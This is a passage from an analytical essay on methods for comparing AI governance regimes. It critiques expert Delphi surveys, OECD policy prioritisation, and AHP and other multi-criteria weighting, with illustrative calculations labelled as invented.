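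Ojanen and colleagues measured agreement by adding up the answers on neighbouring points of a five-point scale. They called the consensus high if the most popular pair of neighbouring points received more than 80% of the answers, medium if it received more than 70%, and low if it received more than 60%. With a panel this small, one person's answer can change the label. For example, 18 of 22 people (82%) thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, which counts as a high consensus, but with 17 (77%) it would have been medium.

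The neighbouring points can also include the neutral one. Nine people thought severe restrictions on ever larger AI models were unlikely, and another nine chose "neutral". The study reports this as a high consensus on "neutral to unlikely", although half of those 18 people took no side.

The first round also contained ranking questions, which Ojanen and colleagues dropped from the second because panellists found them hard to answer and considered many of the options equal. The results of one question support this. In it, 21 people ranked five priorities, with 1 for the most important, and the priorities' total scores were 59, 63, 63, 64 and 66. Random rankings would have given each priority about 63 points, give or take six or seven.

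Citizen participation came last with 66. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that experts want it but prefer technical measures when they are forced to choose. That may be true, but the score can't support it, because 66 is three points away from the total that random choices would give.

### The gap between what experts want and what they expect

In the first round, the panel rated eight statements about the future for probability (from 1, very unlikely, to 5, very likely) and desirability (from 1, very undesirable, to 5, very desirable). The table gives the average ratings. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, imposes stricter duties on riskier uses, and the AI Office is the European Commission body that helps enforce it.

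| Statement, shortened | Probability | Desirability | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaties or international bodies provide robust global governance by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 | +1.47 |
| The EU sets up new forms of citizen participation, such as citizen panels | 2.82 | 4.14 | +1.32 |
| Public infrastructure and open-source systems become a core part of the EU's approach | 3.09 | 3.95 | +0.86 |
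| The AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 | +0.68 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 | +0.65 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 | +0.60 |
| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies and skilled workers elsewhere | 2.64 | 1.86 | −0.78 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up in the next ten years | 4.18 | 1.67 | −2.51 |

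The panel was pessimistic about all eight developments. It rated the six welcome ones as less probable than desirable and the two unwelcome ones as more probable than desirable. On global governance, 86% found the statement desirable or very desirable, but only 27% (six of 22) thought it likely or very likely.

Ojanen and colleagues call this a desirability-probability gap and conclude that the most desirable policies are among those the experts consider least feasible. The first two rows of the table fit that conclusion. But among the welcome developments, the one the panel rated least probable, restrictions on larger models, was also the one it wanted least. Across all six, the rankings by desirability and probability are practically unrelated. The data are therefore better evidence that the experts were pessimistic in general than that they considered the best policies the least likely.

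The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because the two scales measure different things and a difference of 1.47 between them has no unit. The gap also depends on how ambitious the statement is. Panellists rated "robust" global governance by the end of the decade, and would presumably have found some global governance by 2040 more probable and perhaps nearly as desirable.

Some second-round questions came closer to comparing regimes by asking panellists to rate, again from 1 to 5, how important various forums could be for global cooperation on AI. Cooperation on technical standards averaged 3.63, international agreements and treaties 3.58, a new scientific body 3.42 and a network of national AI safety institutes 3.37. Broad cooperation through the UN system came last with 2.79. With 19 raters, the first four averages are too close together to rank, but the UN's is well below them.

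In the Millennium Project's survey, by contrast, a model led by a new UN agency had come second of five. The two panels had different members and questions. The Europeans rated the existing UN system's importance as a forum, whereas the futurists rated the effectiveness of an agency that the UN would first have to create. Still, each result alone would give quite a different impression of how much experts expect from the UN.

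### Enforcement and legal design

Ojanen and colleagues also wanted to find out what would keep the EU's rules useful as AI changes. Lawmakers often rely on technology neutrality, which means regulating what a system does without tying the law to a particular technique. Another tool is the regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under supervision before they have to comply fully. Eighteen panellists rated six such factors for their importance:

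| Factor | Average importance (1–5) |
| --- | --- |
| Sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities to enforce the rules | 4.44 |
| Updating the law through implementing and delegated acts | 3.94 |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI | 3.61 |
| The risk-based approach | 3.61 |
| Developing standards with industry | 3.56 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 3.39 |

Twelve of the 18 panellists gave enforcement resources the highest mark. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the law's durability depends more on whether authorities enforce and update it than on its scope or technical wording. In their comments, several panellists criticised the Commission's weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law, and one wrote, "Regulation will not solve anything on its own." Eighty percent of the panel disagreed or strongly disagreed with continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

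This is the study's most useful result for comparing regimes, because it suggests that a regime with modest rules and a well-funded inspectorate could do better than one with excellent rules and no staff. But enforcement and legal design overlap more than the conclusion implies. The second-ranked factor, updating through delegated acts, is also a matter of legal design, because the Commission can change details without a new law only where lawmakers have written that power into the original one.

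The panellists didn't have to say where the money for enforcement would come from either, which made it easier to support more resources. Five of the 19 second-round panellists were EU policymakers, who may have seen the effects of staff shortages first-hand or may have wanted bigger budgets. Ojanen and colleagues argue that the panel's make-up matters less for this finding because companies also benefit from legal certainty. That is reasonable, but the study can't test it with only one industry respondent.

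The ratings also depended on how a question was worded. When panellists rated the stages of an AI system's life for regulatory priority, infrastructure and computing power came first with 4.05. When asked whether the EU should proactively regulate infrastructure, computing power and chips, their average agreement was only 3.53, and the answers didn't reach even the low threshold for consensus. It seems that people can consider an area important without wanting proactive regulation of it.

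A different panel may also reject what this one approved. Ojanen and colleagues cite a 2023 Delphi study by Stahl and colleagues, in which formal regulation and citizens' juries were among the least supported ways to deal with AI's ethical problems.

### How the OECD reduced 66 options to ten

The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures covered more options than the European study and asked fewer questions about each. Its co-chairs are Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Chancellery. The group's members and OECD staff listed 131 possible benefits, risks and "solutions", of which 67 were solutions. From August 2023 the members rated every item from 0 to 10 on two questions, which the OECD (2023) published in a meeting summary.

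Members rated how important it is for governments to focus on each item, and had to weigh both the size of its effects and their probability. A 10 meant the most important issue of all for governments and the international community, so strictly speaking each member could give only one 10.

For actionability, members estimated how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next 10 to 20 years, assuming political will existed. A 0 meant governments could do nothing meaningful about the item, and a 10 meant they were nearly certain to succeed.

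Actionability assumes political will, so it differs from probability in the European study. A treaty that governments could easily carry out would be highly actionable, even if it is improbable because they don't want it. The phrase "like-minded countries" also excludes the rivals whose consent a global regime would need, and an option that works well among allies may not work at all without those rivals.

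The OECD plotted the items on a chart with four quadrants. Items that scored high on both importance and actionability were "low-hanging fruit", later renamed "policy opportunities". Important items with low actionability needed "dedicated attention", later changed to "heightened attention". The OECD also calculated the variance of the ratings to show where members disagreed. Members asked it to make clear that low actionability means an item is difficult, not that it is a low priority. Some also warned that people tend to give higher marks to what they already know, and thought AI safety had benefited from this.

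By June 2024 the list had shrunk to 66 policy options, and the group had grown to more than 65 experts. The OECD (2024) then had a draft report that prioritised the ten "most important" benefits, risks and policy options. The final version, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), came out in November. A web summary, the OECD's *AI’s potential futures*, lists the ten policy priorities:

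1. clear rules, especially on liability
2. restrictions or bans on harmful uses
3. disclosure of important information about AI systems
4. risk management throughout a system's life
5. measures against competitive races
6. investment in safety research
7. preparing workers for disruption
8. empowering civil society
9. preventing excessive concentration of power
10. policies aimed at specific benefits, such as better healthcare

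The ten numbered options are safer to read as a set than as a ranking, because the summary gives no scores. The meeting summaries don't give the number of members who voted or the rule for turning two ratings per option into a list of ten. The phrase "most important" suggests that the options were chosen on importance alone. But for an earlier exercise on desirable and undesirable futures, OECD staff drew on the top 20% of items by importance and kept only those in the upper half of the actionability scale.

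The rule used to rank the options could easily change the list. An option that scores 9 for importance and 3 for actionability beats one that scores 7 and 8 if only importance counts, but loses if the two scores are added. The list may also reflect more than votes, since the OECD says the report distills research as well as expert insights, and the plan was for members to comment on the draft before a working party of government delegates reviewed it.

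Two of the ten policies, preventing competitive races and preventing excessive concentration of power, are little more than restatements of risks that also appear on the OECD's list of ten. Neither policy specifies a method. A government could write a liability law, but to "mitigate competitive race dynamics" it would first have to choose a treaty, a standard or some other means. An option stated as a goal probably gets support from people who would disagree about the means, which gives it an advantage over a specific rule.

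The list mentions regulatory capacity under concentration of power but has no separate item for enforcement resources, the top factor in the European study. The two panels rated different sets of options, so this doesn't show that they disagree.

### Rating risks with and without mitigation

In late 2025 a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland ran a much larger Delphi, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The study ranks 24 kinds of risk rather than regimes or policies, and the panellists did not rate any mitigations. But they judged each risk under two sets of conditions, and people who compare regimes could borrow this design.

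Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) for the five years to September 2030. Giving 10 points to catastrophic, for example, meant estimating a 10% chance of catastrophe. They rated each risk twice, once assuming that organisations and governments would continue their existing practices without further AI-specific measures ("business as usual"), and once assuming that they would make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks ("pragmatic mitigations").

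Unlike the European panel, these experts got the usual Delphi feedback before the second and third rounds. The software filled in their earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave an answer unchanged.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. Dangerous capabilities had the highest, at 21.5%, followed by AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With pragmatic mitigations, every risk became less severe, but five still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance was 12% each for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, and 11% each for centralisation of power and for inequality and unemployment.

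The figure for competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states, fell by nearly 60%, from 16.6% to 7%, while the figure for centralisation of power fell by only about 40%, from 18% to 11%. The experts may believe that ordinary policy can slow a race more easily than it can redistribute power. One of them argued that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes centralisation hard to reverse by technical means.

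Average severity, however, fell by a similar amount for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale. Fraud, job losses and rogue AI call for quite different policies, so one would expect their effectiveness to vary more. The small spread may mean that many experts lowered their first answer by a standard amount without thinking of any particular measure. They had only a one-sentence description of the mitigations. Saeri and colleagues kept it short because they feared that a figure such as a share of GDP would anchor the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

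The experts also rated who is responsible for dealing with each risk. They gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and comparatively low ratings to companies that supply computing power and data. This is only weak evidence against regimes that work mainly through computing centres, because a supplier can be a convenient place for inspectors to intervene even if it is not to blame for the risk.

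### Objections to the probabilities

Saeri and colleagues raise several objections to the panel's estimate of a one-in-five chance of catastrophe within five years. They describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The panellists were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and research on long-range forecasts has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and the panellists rated the areas they knew best and perhaps feared most. Saeri and colleagues defend the use of specialists on the grounds that telling 24 technical risks apart requires knowledge that general forecasters lack.

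Saeri and colleagues also compared their results with other forecasts. Forecasting tournaments produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but one of them set its threshold at 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues consider their averages broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". That standard is loose enough to count estimates of 2% and 20% as consistent, though a government might well accept the first risk and refuse the second.

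The definition of a catastrophe may matter even more. An event counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparably grave harm to democracy or rights. The first two thresholds equate one death with $100,000 in losses. Losses of $100 billion are much easier to imagine within five years than a million deaths, and estimates of current damage from one or more of the risks already exceeded $10 billion a year. Some of the 21.5% could therefore reflect expensive software failures or cybercrime, and the published averages don't show how much.

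Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the risks as if they were independent, because the outcomes are probably correlated and some categories overlap. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85%.

Another problem is that the experts estimated only harm from AI. Financial crises and cyberattacks on this scale can also happen without AI, and as it becomes part of most software, people may blame it for harms that would have happened anyway. To see how much harm AI adds, the experts would also have had to estimate the same harms from all causes.

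Most of these problems distort the absolute numbers more than the comparison between two conditions. If an expert worries too much and doubles every probability, a fall from 20% to 10% becomes a fall from 40% to 20%, which is still a fall by half.

### Applying the two conditions to regimes

An organiser could keep this design but replace the sentence on pragmatic mitigations with a page describing a specific regime. Panellists would estimate each risk under current policies, a UN agency, supervised computing centres and so on. This would compare each regime with current policies, whereas panellists who rate a regime's effectiveness as "High" can leave the baseline unstated.

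The design would also reveal side effects, because centralisation of power is one of the 24 risks. Supervised computing centres might reduce the danger from weapons but increase the danger from whoever controls the centres. A panel could report both effects, provided the organisers don't suggest that every regime must improve on the baseline.

Comparing five regimes and a baseline would take more work from the panel. An expert who covered all 24 risks under two conditions had to fill in 48 distributions, and six conditions would require 144. Limiting the exercise to the five most serious risks would reduce that to 30.

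Organisers would still have to ask separately about each regime's chance of adoption, as in a policy Delphi, and the answers could reverse the ranking. For example, a strict regime might cut a 20% risk to 8% but have a 10% chance of adoption, while a milder one might cut it only to 15% but have a 50% chance. If current policies continue when a regime isn't adopted, proposing the strict regime lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points on average, and proposing the milder one lowers it by 2.5.

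## Multi-criteria scoring and the choice of weights

A regime's expected risk reduction is the risk reduction it would achieve if adopted multiplied by its chance of adoption, so people who agree on these numbers for a strict regime and a mild one must also agree on which has the higher expected value. No such rule combines effectiveness with legitimacy, so someone has to choose how much legitimacy a government should give up for tighter control of AI. In multi-criteria scoring, the analyst states that choice as a set of weights, which at least lets other people see it and try different weights.

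### The weighted sum

In the simplest version, the scores run from, say, 0 to 100, the weights add up to 1, and each regime's total is:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the regime's score on criterion 1 and w₁ is the weight of that criterion.

A weight works as an exchange rate between criteria rather than a measure of importance. If effectiveness has a weight of 0.6 and feasibility 0.2, one more point of effectiveness makes up for three fewer points of feasibility. Whether that trade-off is reasonable depends on what the scales measure. A feasibility score of 0 could mean that no state would sign or that only a dozen would, and a point represents a larger difference on one of these scales than on the other. People asked only how much more important effectiveness is than feasibility may have different scales in mind, so their answers can't determine the exchange rate.

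### From comparisons to weights

Few people could say offhand that legitimacy deserves a weight of 0.12. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, they only have to compare two items at a time:

1. The respondent takes each pair of criteria and picks a number from 1 to 9 for how much more important one is than the other. On Saaty's scale, 1 means equal importance, 3 a moderate preference, 5 a strong one, 7 a very strong one and 9 the strongest possible.
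2. The analyst enters the answers in a square table with a row and a column for each criterion. If effectiveness beats feasibility by 3, the cell for feasibility against effectiveness gets 1/3. The cells on the diagonal are 1.
3. The analyst derives one weight per criterion from the table.
4. The analyst checks whether the answers fit together.

In a full AHP, respondents also compare the options in pairs under each criterion. Many studies use AHP only for the weights and score the options some other way.

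Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, describe two common ways to derive the weights. Saaty's eigenvector method finds weights w that satisfy Cw = λw, where C is the table of answers and λ (lambda) is its largest eigenvalue. This means that multiplying each answer by the weight of its column and adding along each row gives the original weights multiplied by λ. The geometric mean method is easier. It takes the nth root of the product of the n numbers in each row, then divides that root by the sum of the roots for all rows. The two methods give the same weights for three criteria, but can differ for four or more if the answers are inconsistent.

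Someone who considers A three times as important as B, and B twice as important as C, should consider A six times as important as C. People's answers are rarely this consistent for every pair. When they are, λ, the largest eigenvalue of the table of pairwise comparisons, equals the number of criteria, n. Otherwise it is larger. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1). The analyst divides it by the average index of tables filled in at random (0.58 for three criteria, 1.41 for eight) to get the consistency ratio. By Saaty's rule of thumb, ratios up to 0.10 are acceptable. A low ratio shows that a person's answers agree with each other, but not that the person is well informed.

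### An invented ranking of three regimes

Suppose a panel prefers effectiveness to feasibility by 3 to 1, effectiveness to legitimacy by 5 to 1, and feasibility to legitimacy by 2 to 1. The row for effectiveness is then 1, 3, 5, and the cube root of its product, 15, is 2.47. The rows for feasibility (1/3, 1, 2) and legitimacy (1/5, 1/2, 1) give 0.87 and 0.46. Dividing each result by their sum, 3.80, gives weights of about 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. The panel's answers are slightly inconsistent, because preferences of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1 imply that it should prefer effectiveness to legitimacy by 6 to 1, not 5 to 1, but the consistency ratio is only 0.003.

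The scores in the table are also invented. The last column shows the results if another panel swapped the weights for effectiveness and feasibility.

| Regime | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Legitimacy | Total, weights 0.65/0.23/0.12 | Total, weights 0.23/0.65/0.12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised computing centres | 80 | 20 | 50 | 62.6 | 37.4 |
| UN agency | 55 | 50 | 70 | 55.7 | 53.6 |
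| Decentralised development | 30 | 80 | 45 | 43.3 | 64.2 |

The two panels rank the three regimes in opposite orders, although they agree on every score. More evidence about how the regimes would work could bring their rankings together only if it changed the scores.

A much smaller change is enough to replace the winner. If the weight of legitimacy stays at 0.12, the computing centres lead only while the weight of effectiveness is above about 0.52. Between 0.42 and 0.52 the UN agency comes first, and below 0.42 decentralised development does. At 0.52, effectiveness still counts for about one and a half times as much as feasibility, so panel members could all firmly believe that effectiveness matters more and still disagree about which regime is best. On Saaty's scale, "equal" preference is 1 and "moderate" preference is 3, and the centres lose their lead at a ratio between the two.

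### What adding the scores assumes

Adding weighted scores assumes that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low one on another. This seems fair for some pairs of criteria. A regime that starts work a little later but can change its rules more easily may well be just as good overall. But the assumption gives odd results for feasibility. With the original weights, the computing centres would still rank first, with 58.0 to the agency's 55.7, even if their feasibility score fell from 20 to 0, meaning that nobody could set them up.

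The effectiveness score already depends on who joins. A panel that gives the centres 80 for effectiveness presumably assumes that the main chip-owning states have signed the treaty. If a low feasibility score means that those states will stay out, they can keep training models in their own buildings, and the 80 applies to a situation that won't arise. The weighted sum still counts the full benefit of a working regime and applies only a small penalty, even though the regime probably won't work.

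One remedy is to multiply effectiveness by feasibility. If the feasibility scores stand for percentage chances of adoption, and a regime without members achieves nothing, the result is the regime's expected effectiveness. The agency then ranks first with 27.5, followed by decentralised development with 24 and the centres with 16 (20% of 80). An analyst who wants to keep the weights can use the weighted product, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With the original weights, the agency scores 55.4 and the centres 54.9. Any regime with a zero on one criterion gets a zero overall.

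Pevcin, Debelak and Hržica (2026), in *Validating an AHP-Based Decision-Support Framework for AI Adoption in Public Administration*, tested how much the choice between adding and multiplying scores matters. They studied how ready municipal offices are to use AI, so they ranked organisations rather than regimes. Using weights from 59 experts, they ranked eight profiles, three of real organisations and five made up, by five different methods. Only the middle ranks changed noticeably. A profile with "Maybe" on every criterion came fifth when they added the scores and third when they multiplied them, because multiplying penalises very low scores and it had none. The stable ranks at the top and bottom are weak evidence that the methods agree, because one made-up profile had "Yes" on every criterion and another had "No", and hardly any method could have moved them.

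TOPSIS treats each regime as a point in a space with one dimension per criterion. It ranks regimes by how close they are to an ideal point, made of the best score on every criterion, and how far they are from an anti-ideal point, made of the worst. In the invented example, it gives the same order as the weighted sum. Outranking methods, such as ELECTRE and PROMETHEE, compare regimes in pairs, based on the weight of the criteria that favour one over the other. Some versions of ELECTRE also allow a veto. The analyst could decide that no regime may outrank another that beats it by more than 25 points on feasibility. The centres trail the agency by 30 points on feasibility, so they could no longer outrank it, however effective they were. A drawback of comparing in pairs is that the results can form a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

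A veto on feasibility can also exclude useful proposals. If the few states that make advanced chips signed up, supervised computing centres might achieve a good deal even with most of the world outside. Feasibility can change quickly after an accident, but by then a veto would have removed every ambitious proposal from the list. It seems best to score effectiveness for a stated membership ("if the United States and China join", "if only one of them does") and to estimate the chance of each case separately. The panel would have to answer more questions, but each would have a clear meaning.

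### Rank reversal

Another objection to AHP is that adding a copy of one option can reverse the order of the others, as Belton and Gear (1983) showed in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*. The ranking changes even though nobody has changed their judgments and the copy adds no new information. Critics saw this as a breach of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a third option shouldn't affect the choice between two others.

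The cause is the way AHP originally put options on a common scale. In this "distributive" mode, the analyst divides each option's score on a criterion by the total for all options, so that each criterion's scores add up to 1. Suppose a panel gives effectiveness, feasibility and legitimacy weights of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. With the invented scores, the centres lead with 0.347, followed by the agency with 0.344 and decentralised development with 0.309. If someone then submits a second plan for computing centres that differs only in name and gets identical scores, the agency moves up to first place with 0.260, followed by decentralised development with 0.248, and both plans for centres share last place with 0.246.

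The copy adds 80 points to the effectiveness column, raising its total from 165 to 245, but only 20 points to the feasibility column, raising its total from 150 to 170. Dividing by the new totals makes a point of effectiveness count for a third less and a point of feasibility for only about an eighth less. The panel's stated weights have not changed, but effectiveness now counts for less relative to feasibility, which puts the centres at a disadvantage. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) therefore recommends linking the weights to the scaling. In the example, raising each weight in proportion to its column's new total would restore the old order.

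Lists of governance proposals contain many near-copies. Two of the Millennium Project's five models, for instance, gave the central role to a new UN agency. An analyst who used distributive AHP could change which proposal ranks first by listing two similar agencies separately or as one.

Saaty replied that some reversals are legitimate. In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) borrow a story about a woman who slightly prefers one of two hats. When the shop assistant finds a copy of her favourite, she buys the other hat, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same one. When uniqueness doesn't matter, they recommend the "ideal" mode, which divides each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the total. Adding a copy doesn't change the best score, so the order stays the same.

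The hat story shows that people can have good reasons to change their preference when a copy appears. It's hard to see how it would apply to governance regimes, since a plan for computing centres doesn't become less effective when someone else publishes a similar one. The story would be relevant if the proposals competed for something scarce, such as the few inspectors who understand frontier models, but then the analyst should include that scarcity in the scores. For most comparisons of regimes, the ideal mode is the better choice, and Saaty and colleagues say that all known AHP software offers it.

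Even in the ideal mode, adding a regime can change the ranking of the existing ones if it sets a new best score on a criterion. Suppose the panel with weights of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 adds a worldwide ban on frontier training to the original three regimes and scores it 100 for effectiveness, 0 for feasibility and 20 for legitimacy. The best effectiveness score rises from 80 to 100, which shrinks the centres' lead on that criterion. The agency then overtakes the centres, by 0.63 to 0.61, although the ban comes only third. Saaty and colleagues avoid this by still measuring every regime against the original best scores and letting a new regime score more than 1.

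Mazurek and Calvo describe a rank reversal that occurs without adding options. Astronauts had compared 20 features of a planned lunar station by marking which of each pair was more important, and NASA's manual coded every such preference as 2. Mazurek and Calvo took six of the features and tried larger codes. With the eigenvector method, trash removal ranked above a table for the crew when a preference was coded as 2 but below it when a preference was coded as 6, even though the astronauts' answers were the same. AHP therefore has the same problem as coding "Very High" as 5 or 8, because the ranking can depend on a number chosen for convenience.

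Mazurek and Calvo prove that the geometric mean can't produce this kind of reversal, and in their example it ties the two features whatever the code. Saaty and colleagues reject the geometric mean because it uses only direct comparisons, whereas the eigenvector also uses indirect ones (if A beats B and B beats C, that is evidence that A beats C). The example also supports a defence of Saaty's side that Mazurek and Calvo don't mention. The astronauts' answers already fail the 0.10 test at a code of 3, and the two features change places between 3 and 4. An analyst who followed AHP's rules would therefore have sent the comparisons back before the ranking could reverse.

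### AHP with regulators and officials

In *It's time for Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadzovic, Becirspahic and Mrdovic, engineers at the University of Sarajevo, used AHP twice to rank national options for AI policy. They wanted a method for regulatory impact assessment that smaller countries could use.

In October 2022, civil servants from developing countries compared the importance of eight policy areas, such as scientific research, ethical standards and data infrastructure. They were attending an AI course run by South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, and each compared all 28 pairs of areas. There were probably ten respondents, because the sums of their answers were divided by ten. Inclusion and social well-being got the highest weight, 0.164, and the use of AI in government the lowest, 0.085. The options were three kinds of national AI strategy and doing nothing.

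A year later, 24 participants in a digital summit in Sarajevo compared eight other criteria. This group included people from industry, universities and civil society as well as civil servants. Protection of personal data received the highest weight, 0.175, followed by banning potentially dangerous AI at 0.160. This time the options ranged from doing nothing to a centralised AI regulator with new legal powers.

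The respondents compared only the criteria. Hadzovic and colleagues rated the options, apparently from their own judgement, assigning 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the four options under each criterion. For example, they gave the centralised regulator 0.4 for investment in research and computing, reasoning that a state that chooses to "do the maximum" would probably also support such investment. The totals below come from multiplying these ratings by the weights. The last column shows the totals if every criterion has the same weight.

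| Option | Published total | Total with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **2022: national strategy** | | |
| Focus on inclusion and well-being | 0.326 | 0.325 |
| Focus on science, education and skills | 0.315 | 0.313 |
| Focus on industrial use of AI | 0.259 | 0.263 |
| Do nothing | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| **2023: national regulation** | | |
| Centralised AI regulator | 0.345 | 0.313 |
| Existing regulators with central support | 0.274 | 0.263 |
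| Do the minimum | 0.245 | 0.263 |
| Do nothing | 0.136 | 0.163 |

In 2022 the officials' 28 comparisons changed no option's total score by more than 0.004 and left the ranking the same. In 2023 the comparisons separated the two middle options but did not change the winner. The centralised regulator scores higher than existing regulators on six of the eight criteria. The other two criteria are a free market without new rules and gradual regulation. Existing regulators could win only if these two criteria together received more than half of the weight, and the respondents gave them 15%. Hadzovic and colleagues write that a centralised regulator is preferred "according to the respondents", but the respondents never compared it with any other option.

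Some of the criteria are themselves policies. Someone who gives a high weight to "adopting an AI strategy and an AI regulatory framework" already wants regulation, so it's no surprise that the option with the most regulation wins. A criterion such as "fewer people harmed" would have left open which option meets it best.

The method of averaging may also have distorted the weights. Hadzovic and colleagues used the arithmetic mean of the answers, whereas Saaty and colleagues call for the geometric mean. If one person prefers A by 3 to 1 and another prefers B by 3 to 1, their answers should cancel out, and the geometric mean of 3 and 1/3 is 1. The arithmetic mean is 1.67, which favours whichever criterion the questionnaire lists first. The first-listed criterion came out ahead in 22 of the 28 pairs in 2022 and in 23 in 2023. Inclusion and social well-being, the winner in 2022, was listed first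 in all seven of its comparisons. Arithmetic averaging would produce this pattern, but the organisers may simply have listed the more popular criterion first.

Hadzovic and colleagues also miscalculated the consistency ratio, which they report as 0.099 for both years, just below the limit. They used the row totals of the table of answers, which grow when people state strong preferences, even if those preferences are perfectly consistent. The standard formula gives about 0.06 for 2022 and 0.015 for 2023, so the group's answers were more consistent than reported. In the Sarajevo exercise, they had discarded five of the 24 questionnaires because the answers repeatedly failed the consistency test, and concluded that those people had answered at random. If they used the same formula there, those five people may just have held strong opinions.

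The study still has some value as a record of what officials in smaller countries, who are scarce on most panels, consider important. Neither exercise covered international regimes, although Hadzovic and colleagues support a specialised UN agency for AI, modelled on the governance of nuclear energy.

### Reweighting the Global AI Index

A ranking of countries is a better example of how to test weights. The Global AI Index, from the British news company Tortoise Media, ranks 62 countries by AI capacity, using a weighted sum of seven criteria. The 2023 weights were 0.26 for research, 0.24 for commercial ventures, 0.15 for talent, 0.14 for development, 0.11 for infrastructure, 0.06 for operating environment and 0.04 for government strategy. Tortoise acknowledges that these weights are subjective.

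Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, recalculated the index many times, each time with a new set of random weights. They then built a new ranking from how often each country ranked above each of the others. The United States, China and Singapore kept the first three places. The United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh, South Korea rose from sixth to fourth, Germany rose from eighth to fifth, and Israel and Switzerland dropped out of the top ten.

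A much smaller change, raising the weight of infrastructure from 0.11 to 0.12 and lowering that of the operating environment from 0.06 to 0.05, made Canada and South Korea change places. But when Campello and colleagues kept Tortoise's order of importance and varied only the exact weights, the United Kingdom stayed fourth. Its position therefore depends on the view that research and commercial ventures matter most, not on whether research weighs 0.26 or 0.30. Only a government that accepts this view has reason to take the fourth place fairly seriously.

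Campello and colleagues also found that research correlates strongly with commercial ventures (0.86), development (0.85) and talent (0.76). A country that is good at one tends to be good at the others, so adding up the scores partly counts the same strength several times. A comparison of regimes could easily have this problem. For example, effectiveness and enforceability overlap, so a panel that scores both would reward strict inspection twice.

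In the same random test on the invented example, with every combination of the three weights equally likely, the UN agency comes first in 45% of combinations, decentralised development in 30% and the computing centres in 25%. The centres won under the original weights but would lose under most others. The agency does well under many different weights because it has no very bad score.

However, random weights treat every criterion on the list as equally important on average, so the results depend on how the analyst divides the criteria. Splitting effectiveness into "detecting violations" and "punishing violators", for example, roughly doubles its influence. Campello and colleagues concede that completely random weights also ignore what experts know about the importance of the criteria. The percentages help show which positions in the ranking depend on the weights, but winning 45% of random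 draws doesn't make a regime the best one.

Neither this study nor the one from Sarajevo compares international regimes for advanced AI. Ho and colleagues' grid of functions and objectives has the layout such a comparison needs, but no weights or totals.

### Keeping each participant's weights separate

Most of these problems get worse when an analyst averages the weights of a panel. Suppose the panel in the invented example has two members, one with the original weights and one with the first two swapped. Averaging their weights gives effectiveness and feasibility 0.44 each, and the totals become 54.6 for the agency, 53.8 for decentralised development and 50.0 for the centres. The published ranking would put the agency first, although neither member did. That may be a sensible compromise, since both placed the agency second, but a reader who sees only the average can't tell whether the members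 agreed.

Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex developed multicriteria mapping in the late 1990s partly as an answer to this. He and Sue Mayer tried it on genetically modified crops in Britain, another subject on which experts disagreed about values as well as facts. An interviewer works through the steps with one participant at a time:

1. The participant looks at a common list of options and may add others.
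2. The participant chooses the criteria, in their own words.
3. For each option and criterion, the participant gives two scores, one for favourable assumptions and one for unfavourable ones, and explains what the difference depends on.
4. The participant weights the criteria and sees the result as a chart, with a bar for each option that runs from its pessimistic total to its optimistic one.
5. The participant can go back and change anything that looks wrong.

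The researchers then compare these charts without merging them into a single ranking. They look for options that do well for nearly everyone, options that divide the panel, and the assumptions that explain the widest bars.

In the invented example, the member who cares most about effectiveness might give the centres 90 on that criterion if the main rivals join and 50 if they don't, and give the UN agency 65 and 40. With the other scores unchanged, the centres' bar runs from 43 to 69 and the agency's from 46 to 62. The centres are better if the rivals join and slightly worse if they stay out. A single total of 62.6 for the centres would have hidden this, and its decimal place would have suggested more precision than the underlying judgement has. The 2022 exercise by Hadzovic and colleagues gives the same impression of precision, with its winner at 0.3257 and its runner-up at 0.3151.

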